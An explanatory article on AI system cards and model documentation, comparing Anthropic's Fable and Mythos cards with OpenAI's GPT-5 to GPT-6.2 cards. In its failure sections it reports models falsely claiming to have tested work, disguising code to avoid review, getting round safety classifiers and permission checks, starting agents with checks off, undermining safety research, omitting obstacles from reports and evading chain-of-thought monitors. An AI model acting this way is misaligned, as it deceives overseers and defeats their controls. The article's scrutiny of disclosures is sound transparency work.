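# System cards and model documentation: what AI developers disclose about training data, limitations and safeguards

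## What system cards, model cards and datasheets are

System cards, model cards and datasheets are documents in which the makers of an AI system describe what went into it, how well it works and where it fails. A datasheet describes why and how a dataset's makers collected it, what it contains and what uses it suits. A model card gives a structured summary of a single model's intended use, data, test results and limits. A system card covers the whole system that people use, including the model and the filters, instructions and other safeguards around it. The large AI companies keep most of their training data and many details of how their systems work private, so these documents are often the only public account of why a chatbot behaves as it does. California and the European Union now require some of this disclosure by law.

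### One chatbot, three documents

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that helps pupils with homework. The chatbot is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The company begins every conversation with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the pupil does not see. A filter checks each question before it reaches the model.

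A chatbot may refuse to tell a pupil why two household chemicals explode for several reasons, which look much the same to the pupil. A filter may have blocked the question, or the system prompt may contain an instruction to avoid dangerous experiments. Both facts belong in a system card. The company may also have trained the model itself to decline such questions, which belongs in a model card. Or it may have removed pages about explosives before training, so that the model knows too little to answer, which belongs in a datasheet.

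Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, offers one model as two systems. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that both have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to vetted customers. The system prompt also affects how the model behaves. When Anthropic tested the model on its website, safety instructions in the prompt improved its handling of harmful requests, which a test without the prompt would have missed.

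*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine and the system to the whole car. It criticizes most system cards for still focusing mainly on the model and leaving out other parts of the system, such as caches, data connectors, access controls and logs. If the homework chatbot could search a school's files, the main danger might be who can reach them, and a card about the model would not help readers assess that.

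### Where the documents came from

Datasheets came first, and Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed them in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. They wrote questions for dataset makers in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. An earlier version put legal and ethical questions in a separate group, but product teams tended to avoid them, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the other groups.

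In practice, documentation is often less complete than the design intended. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), a study of public datasets, found that the section on uses was the most complete and the sections on collection and processing were the least complete, often containing no information. Someone tracing a model's odd behaviour would most want the information on collection and processing.

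Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a companion document for models, one to two pages long. What worried them was that errors came to light only after a model was in use. Their example was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The card they proposed has nine sections:

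- model details
- intended use
- factors (groups of people, equipment or surroundings that may affect performance)
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The proposal centred on quantitative analyses, which were test results broken down by age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of these. Mitchell and colleagues asked for less detail about training data. They accepted that developers might be unable to provide full details, for instance because the data were proprietary, and in that case asked only for basic facts about which groups the data contained.

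Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, followed with system cards in February 2022. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses data. The first card covered how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that model cards were not enough because an image classifier may help to flag harmful posts in one system and to recommend posts in another. Meta also foresaw two lasting problems: cards go out of date as systems change, and too much detail could help attackers.

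OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had an early system card of its own for the image generator DALL·E 2, in a file named "system-card" that the *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to. The *GPT-4 System Card*, for a large language model, followed in March 2023. A footnote in it extends the term "system" beyond software to include "use policies, access controls, and monitoring for abuse".

Developers have used these names loosely ever since. Anthropic's *Model cards* page links to a "Claude 3 Model Card" and to "system cards" for later models. Google mostly publishes model cards and Microsoft "Transparency Notes", which Sidhpurwala and colleagues treat as carrying similar information. Hugging Face's *THE LANDSCAPE OF ML DOCUMENTATION TOOLS* lists sixteen formats, grouped by whether they deal with data, models or systems, with a note that the groups overlap.

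These documents have changed more in length than in name. The outside review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* refers to a "200+ page model card", a hundred times the length Mitchell and her co-authors had in mind. Anthropic (2026) now publishes short summaries of its cards on its Transparency Hub, which are closer to the original idea.

### How a model is made, and what outsiders can see

Developers begin by collecting data. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists public web pages, datasets (some of them private) and synthetic data, meaning material that other models wrote. A program called a crawler fetches the web pages. Developers then filter the data to remove duplicates and unwanted material. For GPT-4, OpenAI reports that it reduced the amount of inappropriate erotic content at this stage.

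In pre-training, the model learns from the remaining data by repeatedly predicting the next word. Post-training then shapes how it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. At this stage, OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to refuse certain requests.

Last, the company deploys the model with a system prompt and filters. A filter may block a request or pass it to a fallback model, usually a weaker one. Recent cards often cover both the model and the system around it. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* covers both the coding model's safety training and the sandbox, a closed-off environment where the product runs the model.

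Each stage leaves records inside the company. Outsiders see much less.

| Stage | What the developer knows from its own records | What an outsider can find out alone |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sources, their shares, dates of collection | Visits by the company's crawler to the outsider's own website |
| Training-data filtering | Rules and thresholds; what they removed and how much | Almost nothing, unless the data are public |
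| Pre-training | Model size, computing power, exact training cutoff | A rough cutoff, from questions about dated events |
| Post-training | Who judged the answers, and by what instructions | The resulting behaviour, including refusals |
| Deployment | Every system prompt, filter threshold and rerouting rule | Which requests fail; any prompt the company publishes |

A company can withhold anything in the middle column. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of model size, computing power, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. Meta disclosed less about the training data for Llama 2 than for the earlier LLaMA. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024) by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, the LLaMA card broke the data down by source (67% from one collection of web text, 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub), while the Llama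 2 card mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA observed that such gaps make it hard for readers to tell whether a developer is being deliberately vague or does not know the details.

Partial disclosure can also mislead readers in a less obvious way. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for its current models, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that the company does not publish, and its prompt updates do not apply to the API, which programmers use to send requests to the model. So a researcher who tests Claude through the API and a student who types into the website are using different systems, even when the model is the same.

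### Classifiers, thresholds and overlap with tests

Many of these filters are classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. A typical classifier gives each item a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold above which the score counts as a yes.

If the homework chatbot receives 10,000 questions and 100 of them seek help with a weapon, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 might catch 90 of the 100 and also block 198 (2%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 might catch 98 but block 495 harmless questions. Each harmless question blocked is a false positive, and each dangerous one that gets through is a false negative. Even at the higher threshold, 198 of the 288 blocked questions are harmless, because harmless questions are so much more common. At this threshold the false positive rate is 2%, yet more than two thirds of the blocks are mistakes.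 A card that gives only the first figure makes the filter look better than a card that gives both.

The choice of threshold depends on which errors matter more, and to whom. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the people watching want few missed detections and the people being watched want few false alarms. They recommended that a card list all the error rates and explain which ones the developer prioritized. Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, lists the threshold (0.5) and the range of the four error rates at that threshold (0.04 to 0.14).

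Company cards can be less exact. Anthropic writes that it chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, so they will block some benign requests. It describes false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, a harmless request within the deliberate margin might not count as a false positive.

Calling content "harmful" also involves a choice about whose judgment to use. In a footnote to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI gives the example of a biased classifier that passes a love story about a heterosexual couple but flags a similar one with queer characters. OpenAI adds that developers should specify who finds the unwanted content undesirable.

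Contamination is a different problem that affects test scores. It is an overlap between a model's training data and the material later used to test it, as when a pupil has already seen the exam paper. The smile detector was trained on one part of a photo collection and tested on another, which avoided the obvious form of contamination. Datasheets include a question about such splits. An outsider has no direct way to check for contamination in a model trained on a large share of the web.

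The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing, and it gives some indication of whether the data include a given test question. Anthropic puts it at June 2026 for Fable 5.1, whose card came out on September 1. Test questions that went online in 2024 may well be in the data, while questions written in August 2026 are very unlikely to be. The cutoff reveals little about the age of the material from before that date. A recent crawl can bring in old news articles, so Gebru and colleagues ask both when the data were collected and when the material was created.

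### Who writes the documents, and who checks them

Developers write system cards, model cards and datasheets themselves. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to fill in datasheets by hand because they hoped the work would make people think. They did not intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that the accuracy of a model card depends on the honesty of its creators.

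Companies write these documents themselves, but outsiders take part in the testing. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to probe GPT-4, and acknowledged that the group leaned towards people with higher education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking, Western countries. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and brought in external evaluators for some. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and that where developers do grant deeper access, they can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They argue that a real audit would need such things as training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose, not on whether the disclosures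 are true.

Developers also correct their cards after publishing them, so anyone who relies on a card needs to know which version they have. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and, two days later, fixed figures in three sections that had read "Mythos" where they should have read "Fable".

### What "limitation" can mean

Some documented limitations are measured failures. The second sample card from Mitchell and colleagues, for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, shows that the first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and that a later version did better. Figures like these give readers an idea of how a model will perform, at least under the test conditions.

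Other limitations are general warnings. Anthropic writes "Output quality varies by language" near the start of the Fable 5.1 card but doesn't name a language or say by how much; the multilingual test results come nearly 190 pages later. OpenAI likewise warns that GPT-4 tends to "hallucinate", or produce false or nonsensical content, then reports that it scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world. That figure doesn't show how often either model gets things wrong.

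A limitation can also be a use that the developer considers unsuitable. The smile detector's card rules out emotion detection because the people who labelled the photographs judged how a face looked, not what the person felt. This restriction comes from how people made the dataset, which a datasheet should record, rather than from a failed test.

Even a precise figure applies only to the configuration that the developer tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent carrying out coding and computer tasks, without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, but this result does not show how many such requests would get past the product's safeguards.

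## Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic published three system cards for its most capable model in 2026. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on June 9, and the card for version 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the launch of version 5.2 on November 9. Each card covers two configurations of one model, and Fable has stricter safeguards than Mythos.

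The cards are very long but contain little about training data. The June card is 319 pages long, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Going by the card's table of contents, almost 120 pages assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and 34 assess its welfare. Training data and the training process take up less than one page.

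### Training data in less than a page

Anthropic has hardly changed its description of the training data. In June, it listed the same mix of public, private and synthetic data that it later listed for version 5.1. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the November card has no meaningful differences in this part either.

The most specific passage is about crawling. Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, follows the usual conventions for "robots.txt", a file that website owners use to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. It does not enter pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out). Site owners can recognize its visits in their server logs, so they can check at least some of this themselves. But these promises cover only the pages that ClaudeBot fetches. A public dataset may consist of web pages that somebody else collected under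 other rules, and Anthropic says only that it conducts "due diligence" on such data.

Anthropic mentions "deduplication and classification" as filtering methods but doesn't explain in the card what the classifiers detect. They might remove spam, pornography or pages about weapons. If the model lacks information about a subject, readers can't tell whether filtering is the reason.

Anthropic also hires workers through outside platforms to help shape the model after pre-training. They choose between answers, judge safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The card refers to standards for their pay and working conditions, but the passage about them doesn't give the number of workers, their countries or their instructions. The stated aim of post-training is a model that behaves in line with Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have.

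Neither the June nor the September passage mentions conversations with users. In the launch post for Fable 5, however, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to catch misuse, and that it would not train new models on that data. It presented the rule as a change for business customers, so users of the ordinary app would have to look elsewhere to learn whether their chats may become training data.

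The June passage also gives no training cutoff, although the card reports results on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a school contest held that spring. Readers therefore can't tell from the training section whether the problems came out before the cutoff. The September card gives a cutoff, and its table of contents no longer lists the contest.

Neither table of contents lists a section on contamination, which occurs when a model learns test answers from its training data. Both cards include a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Such lists usually stop a model with web access from looking up answers during a test, but they have no effect on answers it learned in training. The tables of contents also list a "Training data review". In the September card, its subsections cover the model's behaviour during training, such as cheating on tasks,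 rather than where the data came from.

The training sections of the June and September cards leave out:

- the names of the datasets, and how Anthropic obtained the private ones
- the total amount of data, and the share from each kind of source
- when ClaudeBot collected its pages
- the languages in the data, and their shares
- which models produced the synthetic data, and for what purpose
- what the filters removed, at what threshold, and how much
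- whether the data include users' conversations
- any check for overlap with test questions

*Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site deeplearning.ai, notes that Anthropic also did not disclose the model's size and architecture. Meta's card for the first LLaMA model was far more informative about training data than Anthropic's cards, since it gave a percentage for each source.

### Failures that Anthropic measured

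Anthropic gives much more space to the models' failures, though the numbers are often deep in a card. The June summary's paragraph on harmful requests first reports that the new models perform much like earlier ones. Two sentences later it mentions "some regressions" in how the model responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. The results begin on page 77. Anthropic adds that changes to the system prompt on its chat website largely dealt with the problem. Those changes do not apply to the API, so another company's app built on Fable 5 could still have the weakness unless that company writes similar instructions.

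The new model was much more honest about its coding work than an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It gave dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, against 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that cites page 155 of the June card. The card also gives examples of dishonesty from Anthropic's own offices (pages 38 to 40). In one, Mythos 5 told staff that it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

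Page 21 describes a failure that is not quantified but may matter more to scientists. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them from other values or made them up. The only way to tell the difference was to recalculate each figure.

Version 5.1 was worse than its predecessors in some ways. Anthropic reports in the September summary that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models (p. 60). It was also less honest under pressure, and more often followed instructions to assert something it knew was false when it judged the lie fairly harmless. On factual questions without access to sources, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

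According to the September summary, Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, a million completions would include 100 such cases. The summary doesn't give the number of monitored completions, so readers can't calculate how many cases there were.

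In a biology exercise for version 5.2, teams used the model to draw up research plans, which experts then graded. In a passage of the card that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic notes that no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. The model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of a small variation on existing work. Yet the graders also estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. A model can evidently save experts a lot of time even when the resulting plan would probably not work. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the company's higher danger threshold for biology, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it.

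Anthropic also sums up risks in short labels, which can mislead readers who compare versions. The June summary at first called the risk from the model's own misbehaviour "low". On June 25 Anthropic changed this to "very low", to match the body of the card. In September it raised the rating to "low" because reports of incidents in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain. Someone who saved the original June card would see "low" in both summaries and could easily miss that Anthropic had become more worried.

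### One model in two configurations

Fable 5's extra safeguards are classifiers that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for apparent attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 does not answer it, but its fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, can.

If a nursing student asks Fable 5 to explain a blood test in the app and a classifier flags the question as biology, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the student sees a notice about the switch. The same question sent through the API returns a refusal with a category by default. A programmer can write code to try another model, or can ask Anthropic to switch models automatically, in which case the response records the change. Some other Claude products switch automatically, and the customer can't turn this off.

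Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 when its classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they do. The gap between Fable and Mythos therefore depends on the subject of the test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific work. For two cybersecurity tests, it lists only Mythos's scores, so readers can't tell from the page how well Fable performs on them.

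The two names also cover more than two sets of safeguards. At launch, companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software, received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. The September card is inconsistent about this too, describing Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in its summary but "no safeguards" in a later passage on testing. Readers have to check the description of each test to know which version a Mythos result applies to.

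### Why Anthropic accepted false positives

Anthropic knew that the classifiers would flag harmless requests. It explained in the launch post that it had tuned them cautiously to release the model safely and soon. Making them more precise would have taken longer. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" and expected mistaken fallbacks to become rarer after launch. In effect, Anthropic chose a low threshold and relied on the fallback to limit the harm of each mistake, since an answer from Opus 4.8 is better for the user than no answer.

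Anthropic's safeguards were strictest in biology. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, whereas Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic worried that well-funded groups might misuse the model for dangerous research and that models had become better at real laboratory science. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus that carries gene therapies into cells. They did better than specialized protein programs.

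The June card describes another experiment with a similar result. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Graders estimated that such plans would normally take 40 to 95 working days. Three of the teams included specialists in plant disease, but two of the other three teams beat all of them. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With only six teams, though, the difference could be luck.

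The cybersecurity evidence concerned the classifiers more than the model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and did not find one. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic concedes that preventing all such techniques is probably impossible and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

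Anthropic said its cautious safeguards trigger a fallback to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts justified fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false positive rate. It also hides large differences between users. If 1,000 people held one session each, and fallbacks occurred for all 20 biologists among them and 20 of the other 980 people, the average would be only 4%, even though every biologist had been switched to the weaker model. Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that triggered the fallback "sometimes comically" broad.

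Anthropic suspended access to both models soon after launch. When it restored Fable 5, it added a new classifier that it acknowledged flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. On August 7 it loosened the biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing, mainly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Since Anthropic could remove that many within two months, it probably had no strong reason to want most of the biology fallbacks in June.

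In Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the biology safeguards and allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports fewer false positives than at the launch of Fable 5, but the card's summary gives no rate for either version. With Fable 5.2, most of the company's apps send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to the newer Opus 5. Studies that use Fable therefore have to account for the fact that the model answering a question can vary with the topic, the product and the date.

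### Simula's review of the June card

A team led by Michael Riegler at the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, criticized how Anthropic reported some of these results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes the review. The team compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models, so they could judge how well Anthropic documented its results but not whether the results were right.

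Their first complaint is that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or private evaluation methods. Others need a very large computing budget or a configuration that the public API does not offer. In the card's list of corrections, Anthropic admitted on June 25 that it had described a change to the grading of one benchmark, BenchCAD, that it had not yet made when it ran the tests. Outsiders would have struggled to discover that error because the test was Anthropic's internal version. Simula found similar practices across the industry.

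Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that its earlier cards contained, though the summary does not specify which ones. The team also judged that Anthropic still discloses more about contamination than OpenAI or Google. Readers who look only at that comparison would miss the decline in Anthropic's own reporting.

The review most sharply criticises how Anthropic presented the regressions. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which the card covers from page 129, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test its behaviour. Simula gives the ratio without the underlying rates, so the rise could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, which would call for very different responses. The team saw the low prominence given to such results, under a reassuring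 headline, as the clearest sign that Anthropic had made the model look better than the evidence allowed.

The card partly supports this criticism. The alignment paragraph in its summary calls Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 and does not mention the sevenfold increase. The criticism is weaker for self-harm, because the summary does report that decline, although without figures.

Simula also concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. This seems to conflict with other figures from the card. Anthropic reports the best result so far on an outside benchmark for such attacks, and Digital Applied cites a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on coding tasks, against 2.09% with Opus 4.8. The card has separate tests for coding, computer use and web browsing, so the model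 may have improved in one setting and got worse in another, but Simula's summary does not specify the setting. Simula adds that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contains comparable regressions, and treats the problem as industry-wide.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Simula's remaining criticism is that Anthropic lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. The first version of the card supports most of this. In it, Anthropic announced new measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on building the most advanced language models. Its examples included designing machine-learning chips and systems for training a model across many computers. Anthropic wrote that, unlike the other classifiers, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

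Anthropic did disclose that the safeguard existed, but in the introduction to a document of more than 300 pages, and a person who received a weakened answer would have had no sign of it. The launch post, which far more people were likely to read, lists only the three areas where users would get a notice. It also states that Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. A hidden reduction in performance involves no fallback, so that statement could be wrong for affected users. Simula's phrase "advanced tasks" is somewhat too broad, since Anthropic aimed the safeguard at one narrow field.

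Anthropic added the safeguard because it feared that other developers would use Claude to build equally dangerous systems faster, perhaps without equal precautions, though it said it was unsure how serious this risk was. It explained why it hid the safeguard in a statement from its developer account, which frb copied to the discussion site Hacker News in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic expected it to produce very few false positives.

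This argument has some force, because a broader filter would have caught more innocent people. But the few people the hidden filter caught by mistake were worse off, because they would not know it had happened. A student whose biology question goes to Opus 4.8 sees a notice and can complain or try another model. An engineer who gets deliberately weakened help may conclude that the model is bad at the task or that their own idea doesn't work. Since these users could not report the mistakes, nobody outside Anthropic could check that false positives were as rare as it expected.

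Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days. On June 11 it changed the card to describe a safeguard that visibly passes flagged requests to an Opus model, and it promised API users a reason for each refusal. It did this in response to user complaints, before Simula published its review. Simula's summary, published while both models were unavailable, describes the hidden version and does not mention the change. Anthropic had shut the models down for everyone after a US export control order barred foreign nationals from using them.

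Anthropic recorded the change in the card's list of corrections, replaced the description in the introduction, and removed a footnote about the alignment of models under the old safeguard. The corrected card still includes a passage on page 250 about what the hidden version of the safeguard might have meant for the model's own welfare. The new introduction omits the original sentence about visibility, which readers had already quoted on discussion sites on launch day.

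## OpenAI's system cards since GPT-5, beside Google's and xAI's

OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 between August 2025 and November 2026, and published a system card or an addendum at each main step. Its cards contain less than Anthropic's. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called the July card "a light read" by his standards because it lacked many things he was used to finding in Anthropic's. But OpenAI reuses enough wording between cards that readers can compare them to see what it changed.

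### The passage on training data

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the training data in four sentences. It lists public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". It also mentions filtering to maintain quality and to reduce risk, personal information and harmful content.

Most of this wording lasted almost a year. In December 2025, OpenAI used the same sentence about sources for GPT-5.2 in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, changing only the model's name. It kept the sentence in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), where it revised only the part about harmful content. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it cut the whole passage from about 100 words to 23.

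| Subject | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 (March and July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public internet; partners; users, trainers and researchers | The same | "diverse datasets" |
| Personal information | Filters reduce it | The same | The same |
| Harmful content | Moderation API and safety classifiers "help prevent" its use | Safety classifiers "help prevent or reduce" its use | No mention in this section |

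Readers can at least learn from the old sentence about sources that the training data may include text from users. A teacher who pasted an unpublished exam into ChatGPT can't assume that the questions were left out of later models' training data. OpenAI doesn't use everyone's chats, since it refers elsewhere in the GPT-5.6 card to users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, but the training passage doesn't give the number of these users.

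The sentence doesn't distinguish the models. If GPT-5.4 answers questions about Welsh law better than GPT-5 did, the reason could be new data or better training on the same data, and the wording is consistent with either.

Readers can conclude even less from the Astra passage, because almost any large model is trained on "diverse datasets". OpenAI no longer mentions learning from users or removing harmful content here, though it may still do both. In the card's overview, OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment partly to changes in "the composition of our pre-training data", but the section on training data, two pages later, doesn't describe those changes.

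OpenAI discloses more in documents that the law requires, including a statement for California. The *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* adds synthetic data to the list of sources and reports more than a billion images and more than a million hours of audio. Those are the highest bands on the form, so the real amounts could be far larger. OpenAI's system cards give less information about Astra's training data than about GPT-5's, but the European summary more than makes up the difference.

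### What "harmful or sensitive" covers

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, OpenAI described the material it tried to keep out of training as "harmful or sensitive content". It named only one category, explicit material, and gave only one example, sexual content involving a minor. But "sensitive" could also cover a leaflet about contraception, a survivor's memoir or a forum where people talk about suicidal thoughts, and readers can't tell whether OpenAI keeps such material.

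The small changes in wording matter a little. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI named its Moderation API, which outside programmers can use to score text for several kinds of harmful content. Readers could therefore find out how one part of the filter rated a passage, but not what score would have led OpenAI to remove it. By GPT-5.4, OpenAI mentioned only "safety classifiers", which outsiders can't identify. It may have changed the filter or merely shortened the sentence. OpenAI was more candid in adding "or reduce", since no filter of this kind catches everything.

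None of these passages gives a threshold, an error rate or the amount removed, or explains whether the classifiers discard a whole page because of one paragraph. If a filter wrongly removed 0.1% of 10 billion harmless pages, 10 million pages would be missing from the training data. If those were mostly about sexual health, or mostly in one language, the loss could affect the model's answers, and readers would not be able to learn about it from the card.

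OpenAI is more precise about what its models produce. In the GPT-5.4 card, it estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy without other safeguards. OpenAI has also published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, according to its *Deployment safety* page.

### Following one safeguard through the cards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires extra safeguards for models rated "High" for biological and chemical capability. GPT-5.4 has that rating. Its system card says that OpenAI applied these safeguards "as described in the GPT-5 system card", so readers have to consult a document seven months older to find out what they are.

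In that older card, OpenAI explains that it gave GPT-5's reasoning model the High rating as a precaution, as it had earlier for ChatGPT agent. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. For GPT-5.2, which came out between the two, OpenAI calls its general approach to safety "largely the same" as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. The GPT-5.1 card is an addendum to the GPT-5 card, so a reader needs all three documents to understand the approach for GPT-5.2 and still has to guess what changed.

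References like these avoid repetition, but they are accurate only while the safeguards stay the same. A company can adjust a filter at any time, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026. A description from August 2025 can't show whether OpenAI was using the same classifiers and thresholds in March 2026. OpenAI did describe GPT-5.4's cybersecurity safeguards in the model's own card, probably because it was the first general-purpose model to need them at the High level.

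The GPT-5.6 system card describes new safeguards. For two of the three models in the family, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for the largest model, Sol, block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. It acknowledges that they also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. Without a false positive rate, readers can't tell whether the tenfold increase comes from catching more attackers or blocking more harmless users.

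Astra's safeguards also depend on the user. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same question, and neither can learn from the card whether they have been flagged.

A new series of documents now builds on the Astra card. OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra in an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The smaller GPT-6 Luna first appeared in an appendix that OpenAI added to the Astra card on September 22. OpenAI then published an update covering both Luna and GPT-6 Sol (2026) on October 7, and a separate addendum for Luna on October 29. Anyone who tested Luna that autumn would need to know which of the three documents applied on the day of the test.

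### Limitations in the newest cards

OpenAI puts several bad results near the front of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews them in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks at first, so OpenAI adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

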